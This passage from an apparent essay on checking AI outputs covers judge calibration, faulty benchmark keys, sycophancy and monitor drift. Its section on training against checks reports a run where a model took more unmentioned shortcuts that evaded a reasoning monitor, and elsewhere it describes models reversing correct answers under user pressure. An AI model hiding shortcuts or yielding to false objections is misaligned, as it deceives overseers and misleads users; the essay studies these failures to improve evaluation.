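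With shared errors, the same calculation gives 0.95 and 0.069, so the estimated miss rate is 7% when the true rate is 30%. The method also estimates that 85% of the easy answers and 56% of the hard ones are right, when the true figures are 80% and 40%. It counts answers that both checks wrongly passed as right, because two independent checks would rarely make the same mistake. The error can't be detected from the eight counts, because the false estimates reproduce all of them. Estimating six unknowns uses all six frequencies, which leaves none to test the assumption that the checks err independently. Language models share many of their errors, so this problem is to be expected when two of them act as checks.

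A small set of answers known to be wrong would be enough to distinguish a 30% miss rate from a 7% one. With a 30% miss rate, a check would pass about six of 20 wrong answers. If the rate were 7%, it would pass six or more only about once in 500 trials.

Other broken assumptions are easier to notice. Suppose the errors are independent but the checks miss 50% of the wrong answers to hard questions instead of 30%. The calculation then gives the impossible result *a* = 1.08, meaning that the checks pass 108% of the right answers. In *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (2023), Andrés Corrada-Emmanuel uses such results as a warning. Three judges with independent errors can be evaluated on a single set of answers, since there are seven unknowns and seven independent frequencies. If the solution is impossible, the judges' errors were not independent, and one should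 try a different three. But slightly related errors can still give believable estimates that are wrong.

In more recent work on language models that grade one another, Corrada-Emmanuel drops the assumption of independence and works out which scores are logically possible. In Rhodes's study of four models, for example, GPT-4o labelled 41 of 231 conditions checkable and Llama labelled 145. They must have disagreed on at least 104 conditions, and one of them was wrong each time, so at least one model made 52 or more mistakes. A bank that requires every model to be right 80% of the time therefore knows, without an answer key, that at least one of them fails. This reasoning needs only Regnault's assumption that each question has a single correct answer, and it never raises a false alarm. But it detects mistakes only where models disagree, so it would have missed the seven conditions in the credit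 agent's rules that all four of Rhodes's models wrongly called checkable.

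## Deciding what is at fault when a check and an answer disagree

When GPT-4o and Llama labelled the same rule differently, one of them had to be wrong, but the disagreement did not show which. We face the same problem when a check rejects an answer. The French physicist Pierre Duhem described the general problem in *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906). He argued that nobody can test a hypothesis in isolation. To get a prediction from it, a physicist also has to assume that the instruments work, that the theories behind them are true, and that nothing else is disturbing the experiment. If the prediction fails, the hypothesis or at least one of these assumptions is false, but the experiment does not show which.

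Duhem thought physicists were in the position of a doctor, who cannot take the patient apart and has to infer the cause of an illness from symptoms of the whole body. A watchmaker can take a stopped watch apart and examine each wheel until he finds the broken one. Someone trying to find out why a check rejected an AI's answer is often closer to the watchmaker, because it takes little effort to run a script on other dates, swap one tool for another or change a word in the question.

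The fault may lie in the answer, the tool, the statement of the task, or the standard the check compares the answer with, such as an answer key. Logic alone gives no reason to suspect one of these more than another. Duhem left the choice to the scientist's good sense, but we can be more exact if we know some error rates.

### How much blame belongs to the check

The check from the earlier examples has a false-alarm rate of 5% and a miss rate of 30%. If 80% of an assistant's answers are right, an answer that this check rejects is 22% likely to be right. If a better assistant gets 98% right, the same check rejects 49 right answers and 14 wrong ones out of 1,000, so a rejected answer is 78% likely to be right. When more than about 93% of an assistant's answers are right, a rejection is more likely to be the check's mistake than the assistant's, even though the check's error rates have not changed.

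The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* (2002), worked out how a report should change our trust in both the instrument and the hypothesis. In their model, an instrument is either reliable and always reports the truth, or a randomiser whose reports are unrelated to it, and we don't know which kind we have.

Our check fits this model exactly if it has a 65% chance of being reliable, and if a randomiser would pass six answers in seven whatever they were. It then passes a right answer with probability 0.65 + 0.35 × 6/7 = 0.95, and a wrong one with probability 0.35 × 6/7 = 0.30. Let *r* be the share of answers that are right beforehand, *ρ* the chance that the check is reliable, and *a* the share of answers that a randomiser passes. Then

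P(reliable | rejects) = (1 − *r*)*ρ* / [(1 − *r*)*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)(1 − *a*)]

| Right before the check | Chance that a rejected answer is right | Chance that the check is reliable, after it rejects one |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 22% | 72% |
| 86% | 30% | 65% |
| 95% | 58% | 39% |
| 98% | 78% | 21% |

If the check rejects an answer from the weaker assistant, it is slightly more likely to be reliable, because a reliable check would often reject that assistant's answers. A reliable check would reject only one in fifty answers from the best assistant, while a randomiser would reject one in seven from any assistant. If the check rejects two of the best assistant's answers in a row, the chance that it is reliable falls to about 3.5%.

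This result applies only if the 98% figure holds for questions like the one in dispute, so it doesn't give good systems a general licence to ignore their checks. An assistant that gets 98% of date questions right may get only half of the ambiguous ones right, and those are the ones people object to. The figure also has to come from cases with known answers, not from the assistant's own confidence. Finally, the model assumes that a script is either truthful or random, so it doesn't cover one that counts both end dates every time.

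### Answer keys that turned out to be wrong

Answer keys are checks too, and as models have improved, the keys have increasingly been at fault. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished research calculations from theoretical physicists. The researchers first marked the best agent, which used GPT-6 Astra, wrong on several problems that it had in fact solved. When they consulted the experts who had supplied those problems, they found subtle errors in the experts' own solutions. After the experts corrected them, Astra's answer was right in every such case, and its final score was 49 out of 50.

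Astra's answers gave the experts a reason to look again, but they rejected the old solutions because they could find an error in their own derivations. However, they started from answers marked wrong, so they would not have found an error that an expert and the model had both made. The prompts for two other problems had left a convention open, and Chandra and colleagues widened the answer key to accept the conventions that the agents had used. That seems fair, but they decided it after seeing the answers.

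The tests that grade programs can be wrong in a similar way. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems taken from real projects, and a solution counts as correct if it passes hidden tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team verified every issue they raised. The audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of the audited problems, or about 82, which is at least 16% of the whole set.

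In one problem, the hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a correct program that gives the function another name fails. Anyone can see this by reading the description and the tests side by side, without trusting a model. In another, the tests cover three faults that the original programmers fixed at once, but the description mentions only one.

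Passing a faulty test can be a sign that the model has seen material from the project before. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the task description did not specify, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes.

OpenAI advised developers to use another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then audited that as well. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken and withdraws the advice. Software agents helped to find the faults, but five engineers also reviewed each suspect task, judging it for themselves from the problem, the tests and the reference solution before they saw the automated analysis. The engineers found more tasks than the agents did in which the tests let incomplete programs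 pass.

### Two audits of Humanity's Last Exam

In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) examined five physics tests and the written physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions from many fields. For four of these six tests, physicists reviewed the questions on which the graders had rejected every attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol and decided what was at fault.

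| Test | Rejected answers reviewed | Faulty question or key | Grader rejected a right answer | Model was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (physics) | 98 | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| PHYBench | 56 | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 22 | 18 | 3 | 1 |

Some of these faults are easy to confirm. One answer to a PHYBench problem gave the tension in a rope as *P*/(3√6), and the answer key had (√6/18)*P*. The two expressions are equal, but the grading program compared their form and gave no credit.

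A question from Humanity's Last Exam concerns four stars. To one observer, every pair of stars appears the same angle apart. To a second observer moving relative to the first, stars 1 and 2 are 90° apart and star 3 is 135° from both. The question asks for (1 − cos θ₁₄)/(1 − cos θ₃₄), where θᵢⱼ is the angle the second observer sees between stars i and j. The answer key gave −√2, which is impossible because a cosine is never more than 1, so neither the numerator nor the denominator can be negative.

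One can also check the model's answer, 2 − √2. In relativity, the ratio of (1 − cos θ₁₂)(1 − cos θ₃₄) to (1 − cos θ₁₄)(1 − cos θ₂₃) is the same for all observers. It is 1 for the first observer, who sees equal angles, so it is 1 for the second too. The fraction in the question therefore equals (1 − cos θ₁₂)/(1 − cos θ₂₃), which is 1/(1 + √2/2), or 2 − √2.

Few of the cases are this clear, and the reviewers did not work blind. For the four tests in the table, they were doctoral students in physics who saw the model's answer and an AI-written preliminary review along with the answer key. Two of them reviewed 84 of the 98 questions from Humanity's Last Exam and disagreed about 24, which a third review settled. In 13 of the 24, they disagreed about whether the question or the model was at fault. Even if the third review had blamed the model for all 13, the model would have been wrong on at most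 21 of the 98.

The corrected score deserves more caution. GPT-5.6 Sol's average on these physics questions rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after Ansari and colleagues removed the 86 faulty ones. But nobody reviewed 104 of the 116 remaining questions, because the grader had accepted the model's answers to them in the run that selected questions for review. The result for CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 questions on the physics of solids and liquids, is better evidence. Experts reviewed every question regardless of how the model had done, and were asked to outline their own approach before reading the reference solution. They found defects in 30 questions, repaired 29 and dropped one, and the model's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%. The experts were allowed to use AI tools, though, so they may have shared some of the model's mistakes.

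Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed the whole exam in *HLE-Verified*. Outside experts judged each question and answer, several models tried each question eight times, and another group of experts made the final decision. They accepted 668 questions unchanged. When a question seemed repairable, two teams of experts independently proposed corrections, and the final group chose or combined them. This produced 1,143 revised questions. The other 689 remain undecided because the reviewers disagreed or lacked the specialist knowledge. Having an undecided category is useful, since many audits force every case into right or wrong. Eight models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the new version, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions whose wording or answer had been wrong.

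Model answers can help reviewers choose which questions to check, but they don't settle whether the answer key is wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistical reasoning, flagged every multiple-choice question that at most one model had answered correctly and compared those questions with the original exam materials. The comparison confirmed two errors in the answer key of a high-school exam. The other flagged questions were hard, or depended on a picture or another question.

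### When a tool contradicts the model

A system can weigh a tool's result against its own answer only if it notices the conflict. In the early study *Tools Fail*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2024) distinguish between detecting a failure, finding its source and planning a recovery. They gave five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 300 arithmetic problems along with the output of a broken calculator that changed a digit, shifted the size of the number or reversed its sign. The models often copied the wrong number and invented a justification for it. Telling them the tool could be wrong and asking them to verify its output helped considerably. GPT-3.5, when asked to explain its reasoning, went from 46% correct to 81%.

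Newer models do the same. Yang and colleagues, whose corrupted code executor led models to abandon right answers, also corrupted web search results. When the results contained a plausible wrong value, the 14 models gave it as their answer 68.0% of the time, and 56.4% of the time on questions they could answer unaided. All 14 knew that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, yet several changed their answer to Albert II, a monkey, after reading the altered results. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.8 and two other strong models adopted the wrong value about half the time.

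Some models' written reasoning included doubts about the result, and sometimes the correct value, but they still gave the user the wrong value without a warning. Instructions to verify results made this less common for all three tools in the study and largely preserved accuracy when the tools were right.

Agents notice a fault far more readily when it comes with an error message. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, ran 1,920 trials in which a tool failed openly, silently returned a wrong value in the right format, or worked normally. Six models treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of the open failures and 58.8% of the silent ones. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of the trials where nobody had planted a fault, partly because the test environments produce some errors of their own. The 32-point difference between the last two rates is therefore a better measure of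 how well the models detect silent errors than the 58.8% alone.

In Kraishan's trials, a line in the prompt asking the agent to check each result made no difference to detection. This may be because the models had nothing to check against. A model can redo a multiplication or remember who orbited the Earth first, but it can't know from memory which files are in a folder or how much money is in an account. If so, a general instruction to be suspicious helps only when the system has another way to get the answer, and otherwise the system needs a second source.

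Making a model stick to its own answers more often is no solution either. In *MemToC*, Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues (2026) asked small open models 542 factual questions without tools, then again with a tool result known to be right or wrong. When the model's first answer was right and the tool was wrong, the four models trained to follow instructions kept their answer only 6.5% to 17.1% of the time. When the model was wrong and the tool right, they followed the tool 86.0% to 93.1% of the time. A model that always trusts tools would score perfectly on the second measure and zero on the first, so an evaluation needs both.

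Extra training can easily make a model better at keeping its right answers but worse at following correct tools. After training on examples of both kinds, the model Mistral kept its right answers 53.4% of the time, up from 10.9%, but followed correct tools only 57.9% of the time, down from 86.0%. When a tool returned an error message, it held back from answering in 16.2% of cases, down from 73.9%.

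### When the user contradicts the model

A user's objection is like a tool result reported without its method. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), asking "Are you sure?" made models change 4% to 11% of their answers. When users asserted something false, the models reversed 13% to 27.5% of their initially correct judgements. Agents can also act on a false accusation. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) tests this by having a user wrongly criticise work that an agent has finished correctly. It then measures what the agent does to the files, because a polite reply may hide real damage.

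Models can be trained not to give way, but *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns that such training can also stop them from accepting a correction that comes with evidence. Varlamov and colleagues found the same trade-off with tools. *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026) instead has the agent write down its claims, evidence and confidence before it reads the user's reply, so that it can compare any objection with what it had relied on. This should help if the agent wrote "I counted both end dates", but much less if it wrote only "I counted the working days".

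Yang and colleagues found that models adopted the executor's corrupted numbers much more often when they came from a tool than when the user supplied the same numbers. A system with this habit will tend to accept its own script's result over the user's, whichever is right.

### Adjusting a check until it agrees

People who expect a particular result usually look for faults in a check that contradicts it, and stop looking when it agrees. In 1915 Albert Einstein and Wander de Haas measured the gyromagnetic ratio of the electron, which relates its magnetism to its rotation. Their theory, in which electrons orbiting inside atoms produce the magnetism, predicted a value of 1. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the historian Peter Galison found that they stopped looking for errors when their value agreed with the theory. Other physicists thought the measurement important enough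 to repeat many times, and eventually agreed on a value close to 2.

Einstein and de Haas may have been honest, and each correction they made may have been sound. But if an apparatus has several faults that push the result in different directions, correcting them one at a time may produce the expected value before all of them are fixed. An experimenter who stops there has used the result to decide when to stop making corrections.

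Rerunning a check until it passes has a similar effect. If the errors in each run are independent, as they might partly be for a language model acting as judge, a check that misses 30% of wrong answers will pass a given wrong answer at least once in five runs with probability 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. If 800 of 1,000 answers are right, nearly all of those 800 eventually pass, but so do 166 of the 200 wrong ones. Only 83% of the accepted answers are then right, compared with 93% after a single run and 80% with no check. A script gives the same result every time, but the assistant may instead edit the script until it prints the expected number. Garwin suspected that Weber's group had adjusted its thresholds in a similar way.

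But instruments seldom work at first, and experimenters have to adjust them. The physicist Giacomo Morpurgo searched for free quarks, particles that would carry one or two thirds of the electron's charge. He used a modern version of the apparatus Millikan had used to measure that charge. At first it gave charges of every size, which fitted neither the theory that all charges are whole multiples of the electron's nor the theory that some are fractions of it. When he moved the plates further apart, he got only whole multiples. After some theoretical analysis, he concluded that the apparatus now worked, and reported that he had found no free quarks.

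Andrew Pickering, a sociologist and historian of science, holds that experiments in general succeed the way Morpurgo's did. Morpurgo adjusted the apparatus and his theory of how it worked until they supported one of the two theories of charge that he was willing to accept. Franklin answers that what Morpurgo was willing to accept hardly matters here, because experiments since Millikan's had established that charge comes in units. An apparatus that gave every possible value had therefore failed a test on a known case, and Morpurgo was right to repair it before using it to look for fractions.

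Franklin's reading better explains why the first results were suspect. It does not fully settle whether Morpurgo stopped adjusting his apparatus at the right moment, because whole multiples were both the known result and one of the two possible answers to his question. An apparatus that could not register a third of a charge might have produced the same readings. A stronger test would have been to show that the adjusted apparatus could register a fractional charge, though nobody had a known fractional charge to try it on. The Stanford physicist William Fairbank later reported observing fractional charges. Pickering says only that adjustment worked out differently for the two men. Franklin objects that such charges either exist or don't, so one of the men had made an error, and physicists should look for it.

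Whether an adjustment is a repair or a fudge depends mainly on what the person uses to judge it. Morpurgo could defend his adjustment by pointing to decades of measurements that did not depend on his experiment. Einstein and de Haas, on Galison's account, had only the value they were trying to establish. An assistant is repairing a script when it changes it because the script gives the wrong count for a week that anyone can count by hand. If the assistant changes the script only because it disagreed with the assistant's answer, their next agreement is no evidence that the answer is right.

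### An order of diagnosis

Someone facing a disagreement can take the parts in this order:

1. Run the check on a known case that resembles the disputed one.
2. Restate the question from the user's own words.
3. Change one component at a time and keep the rest fixed.
4. Report what remains open.

The first step is to run the check on a case with a known answer, because this takes little work and can rule out a broken tool. If the check fails, its verdict on the disputed answer no longer counts, though the answer may still be wrong. Restating the question comes next, before any change of tool, because a better tool won't correct a misreading of the question. Whoever runs the check should decide beforehand how many reruns or repairs to allow, and should record the versions that disagreed as well as the one that agreed.

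In the working-days example, the script and the assistant both gave 10 for 2 to 13 March 2026, and the user said 9. An ordinary week is a useful known case. Someone who is away from Monday to Friday uses five days of leave, and the script gives 5, so it counts leave correctly. The user may be leaving out the first day, which is the right way to count a delivery time, since an order placed on Monday and delivered on Friday arrives on the fourth working day after the order. The two numbers can therefore differ without either side having made an arithmetic mistake.

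The assistant then rereads the question and notices that it had chosen, without saying so, to count the working days in the period rather than those that pass between the two dates.

Next it changes one part of the calculation. Leaving out the first date turns 10 into 9, the user's number. Leaving out the last date instead also gives 9, and so does keeping both dates and treating Monday 9 March as a holiday, which it is in the Australian state of Victoria. Three different changes therefore account for the user's number equally well, which is a small example of Duhem's problem. It can distinguish between them by trying other dates.

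| Way of counting | 2 to 13 March | 2 to 6 March | 1 to 6 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both dates included | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| First date left out | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| Last date left out | 9 | 4 | 4 |
| Both dates included, holiday on 9 March | 9 | 5 | 5 |

A user who counts four working days from Monday 2 to Friday 6 March is leaving out either the first or the last date. Starting the count on Sunday 1 March instead shows which. The result is five if the first date is left out, because a Sunday is not a working day anyway, and four if the last date is left out. This test works for a program whose convention nobody has documented. With a person, it is quicker to ask what the number is for.

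The assistant can therefore report that the period contains ten weekdays if both end dates count, and nine if one end date is left out or one of the weekdays is a public holiday, then ask which count the user needs. If the user is booking leave and no public holiday falls in the period, the assistant should keep its answer of 10, however firmly the user said 9. If the user is counting working days after the date of an order, the assistant should withdraw the 10, even though its script had no bug.

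## How long a calibration lasts and where the chain of checks ends

Knowing a check's error rates makes a disagreement much easier to diagnose. But those rates come from a trial of one version of the check, with one set of questions, at one time. Anyone who uses them later assumes that nothing important has changed. The trial also relied on answers settled by other means, and those could be wrong too. People who calibrate thermometers and scales for a living face both problems.

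### Range, time and traceability

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) keeps the country's measurement standards and calibrates other laboratories' instruments against them. According to NIST's *metrological traceability*, a calibration result applies only to the device tested, at the time of the test. It does not cover another device of the same model or guarantee how the tested one will behave next year.

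NIST sets no general date for the next calibration. *Recommended Calibration Interval* (2010) makes the interval depend mainly on the accuracy required, the stability of the instrument and the conditions of use. Laboratories can track how fast their standards drift by regularly comparing them with one another and plotting the results. At recalibration, NIST also wants a record of how the instrument reads before anyone adjusts it, because otherwise nobody could tell whether the readings since the last calibration were sound. Kacker, in *Why and When Should One Calibrate a Measurement System*, warns that the stated uncertainty of a measurement stops being valid once the system goes out of calibration, and that recalibration may look like a needless expense when there is no sign of trouble.

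Every calibration compares an instrument with a more accurate reference, which must itself have been calibrated. A measurement result is traceable if a documented, unbroken chain of such comparisons links it to a stated reference, and each comparison adds uncertainty. Until 2019 the chain for mass ended at a single metal cylinder, the international prototype of the kilogram. Calibrating very small weights took many comparisons, and the uncertainty grew in proportion to their number.

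AI developers build chains like this too, often without adding up the uncertainty. Suppose people label a set of answers as right or wrong, and a strong model disagrees with them on 5%. The developer then uses the strong model in place of people to calibrate a cheap judge, which disagrees with the strong model on 10%. The cheap judge's true error rate could be anywhere from 5%, if it is right wherever the strong model is wrong, to 15%, if it repeats all the strong model's mistakes, though the developer would naturally report 10%. Language models share enough errors to make 15% the safer guess.

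NIST's guide also gives a counting example that fits the working-days question. A technician who examines 100 white blood cells and finds 63 neutrophils, a common type, relies on two standards: the whole numbers, which nobody disputes, and a description of what makes a cell a neutrophil. The assistant's count of 10 relied on the whole numbers and a rule about which dates to include. To trace the result properly, the assistant would have had to follow that rule back to a leave policy or a delivery contract, and it consulted neither.

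### Calibration as modelling

Eran Tal's *Measurement in Science*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, helps explain why calibrations have limits. It distinguishes an instrument's reading from the outcome of a measurement. A reading is a state of the instrument, such as the digits on a display, while an outcome is a claim about the object. Inferring an outcome from a reading requires assumptions. A measuring rod changes length with temperature, for example, so the same reading can mean different lengths depending on whether we correct for this. The 10 that the script printed is a reading, and "She will use ten days of leave" is an outcome that follows only if she is booking leave, both end dates count, and no public holiday falls between them.

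Tal (2017), in *Calibration*, argues that to calibrate an instrument is to construct models (simplified descriptions, not AI systems) of the measuring process, derive predictions from them and test the predictions. On this view, "the judge has a false-alarm rate of 5%" is a prediction about the next set of answers, and it can be wrong. Kadaboina used a panel of three Claude models that decided by majority vote. With the same prompt and model versions, it rejected 5% of the programs labelled correct in one collection of coding problems and 42% in another. Anyone who treated the false-alarm rate as a property of the judges alone would have predicted the same rate for both. A better description would include the quality of these reference programs, because some that the panel rejected had real bugs that the tests had missed.

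How detailed the description has to be depends on the task. *Calibrating Statistical Tools* (Dethier 2022) extends the idea of calibration from physical instruments to the statistical methods of climate science. Early studies reduced their data to a single number, the average global temperature, which was arguably reliable enough to detect a change in the climate. It could not identify the cause, because a brighter sun and more carbon dioxide affect the average in much the same way. Climate scientists therefore turned to patterns across regions and heights in the atmosphere, where the two causes have different effects. Likewise, an AI judge that reliably spots programs that crash may be no use for spotting programs that answer the wrong question.

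Tal also argues that calibration does not strictly need a standard, although standards help keep large networks of measurements consistent. Outcomes can be trusted because they are consistent across different instruments and the descriptions behind them. But the encyclopedia entry points out that a bias common to all the measurements would leave them in agreement. Language models often make the same mistakes, so a developer who calibrates them only against one another runs a large risk of missing those mistakes.

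### What ends the calibration of an AI check

A check can go out of calibration even if the check itself doesn't change. In the earlier example of 200 date questions, the assistant made ten counting slips and 30 misreadings, and its script caught only the slips, so the script's miss rate was 75%. If the developer moves to a newer model that never slips but misreads just as often, the same script's miss rate rises to 100%.

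| What changes | Which figures become doubtful | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| New version of the model acting as judge | Both error rates | Repeat the whole trial |
| New version of the assistant | The share of right answers, and the error rates if it makes different mistakes | Draw a new sample of its answers |
| New prompt or tool | Both error rates, for a judge | Repeat the trial; for a short script, retest the rule that changed |
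| Questions outside the tested range | Both error rates on those questions | Settle new known cases from that range |
| Training against the check | The miss rate above all | Test on answers from the trained system, and add a check that played no part in training |

Argyle, Busby and Gubler give an example of the range problem in *AI All The Way Down*, an essay about social science done with AI. If a researcher wants a model to mark emotional appeals in politicians' speeches, one careful approach is to define an emotional appeal in the prompt and compare the model's labels with a standard. The researcher has to repeat that work for each new concept or type of text. Argyle and colleagues also point out that changing the wording or order of a prompt can have sizeable effects even if its meaning stays the same.

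Kadaboina notes that companies update hosted models without a new version number, and that these models can give different answers to the same question even with the randomness setting at zero. One way to catch unannounced changes is the regular comparison that NIST recommends for drift. Suppose a trial found that a judge misses 30% of wrong answers. Every week somebody gives the judge 50 new answers that are known to be wrong, and expects it to pass about 15. If the rule is to investigate when it passes 22 or more, an unchanged judge will cause a needless investigation about once in 40 weeks. The rule has an 84% chance of catching a jump in the miss rate to 50% in the first week, and would take three weeks on average to catch a rise to 40%.

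### Training against the check

The last row of the table has no close parallel in thermometry, because a bath of water does not change its temperature in response to earlier readings. Measurements of people are a closer parallel, since people react to being studied. In *From Truth to Trust*, Nagarjuna (2026) treats the randomised drug trial as a kind of calibrated instrument, in which random assignment, blinding and a plan registered in advance limit how far people's behaviour can distort the result.

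*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts, meaning ways of scoring well without doing the task as intended, was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too. Written reasoning helps people monitor models because a model often mentions its shortcuts there. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in the forum series *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often related terms appeared, fell by 61% over the run, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

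This was a small run and not part of any released model. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer took the reasoning into account, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop.

Suppose that a monitor catches exactly the shortcuts that the model mentions, and that the number of shortcuts also grows by 26%. For every 100 shortcuts at the start, the monitor catches 89 and misses 11. By the end there are 126, of which it catches 80 and misses 46. The monitor's count has fallen by about a tenth, although shortcuts have become about a quarter more common. Correcting the final count with the original miss rate gives an estimate of only 90.

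Training can improve a system while ruining the check on it. Suppose an assistant gets 800 of 1,000 answers right, and the check has a false-alarm rate of 5% and a miss rate of 30%, so it catches 140 of the 200 wrong answers. Training then turns half of those 140 into right answers and the other half into wrong answers that pass. The assistant's accuracy rises from 80% to 87%, but all 130 remaining errors pass the check, which now rejects only right answers. The pass rate rises from 82% to almost 96%, though only 86% of the answers that pass are right. If the developer corrects the new pass rate with the old error rates, the formula estimates that 101% of the answers are right. That impossible result is the only sign in these figures that the old error rates no longer apply, and a slightly smaller change would have kept the estimate below 100%.

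Developers will still train against checks because doing so can improve systems, as it does in this example. They should keep at least one check out of the training and measure its error rates on answers from the trained system. Google cites the Argon result to illustrate why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

### Who should hold the known cases

A set of known cases can become a less reliable test when developers use it repeatedly to choose between prompts, even if they never read the cases. Suppose a developer tries 20 prompts for a judge on the same 20 wrong answers and keeps the one with the fewest misses. If every prompt has a true miss rate of 30% and their errors are unrelated, there is a 51% chance that the chosen prompt misses two or fewer, and so appears to have a miss rate of 10% or less. Kadaboina chose prompts on some of the same problems that the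 main trial later used, and warns that the false-alarm rates probably look better than they should.

Metrologists kept the old kilogram out of daily use for a similar reason, because handling could have changed it. They did routine work with copies and took out the original only about once every 50 years. Developers could likewise keep a working set of known cases to use as often as they like, and a reserve that somebody else holds and seldom uses. But nobody would know how much the working set had degraded until the reserve was used. The international bureau in charge of the kilogram had the same trouble with its working standards, because it hardly ever used the original to check them.

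Whoever holds the reserve should not train the system, adjust the check, or gain from a good score. Reporting only one result, for a finished version, also helps, because a developer who sees a score for every draft can choose among them by score. Under NIST's guide, whoever provides a measurement result has to document how it connects to the reference, and whoever uses the result has to judge whether that is adequate for the purpose. A company that sells an AI assistant would therefore state which versions and questions it tested, when, and with what error rates. A bank that buys the assistant would decide whether this is good enough for loan applications, preferably after trying some cases of its own.

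### The regress that remains

The known answers used in a calibration have to come from somewhere. Kadaboina argues that this problem is "structural, not a tuning issue" wherever one language model judges another. To measure a judge's accuracy on programs, we need to know which programs are right. Tests can show this only in part, because they miss bugs. Writing better tests means doing the work that the judge was supposed to do, and a stronger judge would need its own accuracy measured. Kadaboina considers bringing in right answers from outside, adjusting the judge statistically, and taking the language model out of the judging. The first two still need the labelled answers that the judge was meant to replace, so Kadaboina prefers the third, with a simple program that compares a claim with its recorded source.

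The argument shows that model judges checking one another cannot supply their own right answers, however many are added. But this is a smaller problem for calibration than it seems, because labels for a few hundred answers can give usable error rates for many thousands of similar ones. Kadaboina's solution leaves part of the problem unsolved, because finding a laboratory value in the patient's record does not show that the diagnosis is correct.

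Argyle and colleagues extend the worry to research as a whole. They imagine AI systems that choose the questions, collect or simulate the data and write up the results, which AI reviewers then assess. Later AI projects read the published work, and future models train on it. Small errors at one stage become the basis for decisions at the next. They contrast this with a calculator, which has an agreed standard of correct output. No such standard exists for whether an AI conversation partner is realistic or a literature review is complete. A person would need to know nearly all of the literature to judge whether a review is complete, yet people often use AI in fields they don't know well.

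Argyle and colleagues give examples rather than measurements, so their essay does not show how often such errors build up. They do not think an infinite regress is fatal in itself. They recommend comparing AI output with a concrete standard chosen in advance and, in the longer term, having researchers agree on shared standards.

### Where people stop, and what it costs

People do stop checking at some point, and each place to stop has its own cost.

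The chain of checks can end with visible practical success, as it could for Collins's laser builders and for someone whose script opens a locked file. But many errors show up late or never. A supplier who miscounts the working days before a delivery, for example, finds out when the customer complains.

A chain of checks can end in a definition or convention. The kilogram is now defined by a fixed value for the Planck constant, a number from quantum physics, so no laboratory can find that value to be wrong. Tal (2013), in *Old and New Problems in Philosophy of Measurement*, describes how the physicist Ernst Mach applied this idea to thermometers. Mach held that there is no fact about which liquid expands most evenly until people choose one as the standard. The drawback is that checking against a definition can't reveal faults in the definition. If "correct" meant matching the answer key of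 Humanity's Last Exam, the physicists who reviewed its questions could not have found any errors in the key.

Anyone who can follow the proof behind Freivalds's test of a matrix product can also read the few lines of code that run the test. A checker this small can answer only a narrow range of questions, because somebody has to state each question exactly. The code also depends on a compiler and a chip that the reader has not inspected, and Thompson showed that a compiler can be corrupted.

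The chain of checks can end in a provisional assumption. Scientists can start from a standard they know is imperfect and correct it later, as they did with thermometers. According to Tal, the philosopher Bas van Fraassen thinks this looks circular only to someone who demands a starting point without any assumptions. Even official standards remain open to revision. In 2019, NIST reissued its 1999 certificate for a cast-iron reference material after re-evaluating the uncertainties. Ending the chain this way requires later evidence that could overturn the assumption, and somebody who will act on that evidence.

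The chain of checks can end in **agreement among competent people**, which is Collins's answer and the likeliest one for many AI checks. NIST says that a classification, such as the identity of one letter in a strand of DNA, cannot be traced to a unit of measurement, only to a reference that the relevant community accepts. "This summary is fair" is also a classification. But competent people can be wrong together, and in a deep dispute they also disagree about who is competent. They may stop listening too early, as physicists arguably did with Weber's last defence. Some concepts also don't fit a single standard. According to the encyclopedia entry, the philosophers Nancy Cartwright and Rosa Runhardt hold that poverty has too many sides to fit one scale without losing some of its meaning. A judge's single score for "quality" has the same weakness.

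The best place to stop checking depends on the question. Checks on an exact calculation can end at a small checker, and those on a count of leave days at the employer's policy. For a medical diagnosis or a legal opinion, people usually have to rely on expert agreement and keep it open to revision.

### Whether a system can do all of this to itself

There is a good case that a capable AI system needs no outside party. It can trace what its check rests on, plant errors, run consistency tests, look up public records and plot its own drift. Some systems can also get evidence that they did not write. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes Adam, a robot that formed hypotheses about yeast genes, chose and ran laboratory experiments, and revised its hypotheses in light of the results. King remarks that "nature is honest", meaning that the physical world does not try to deceive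 the experimenter.

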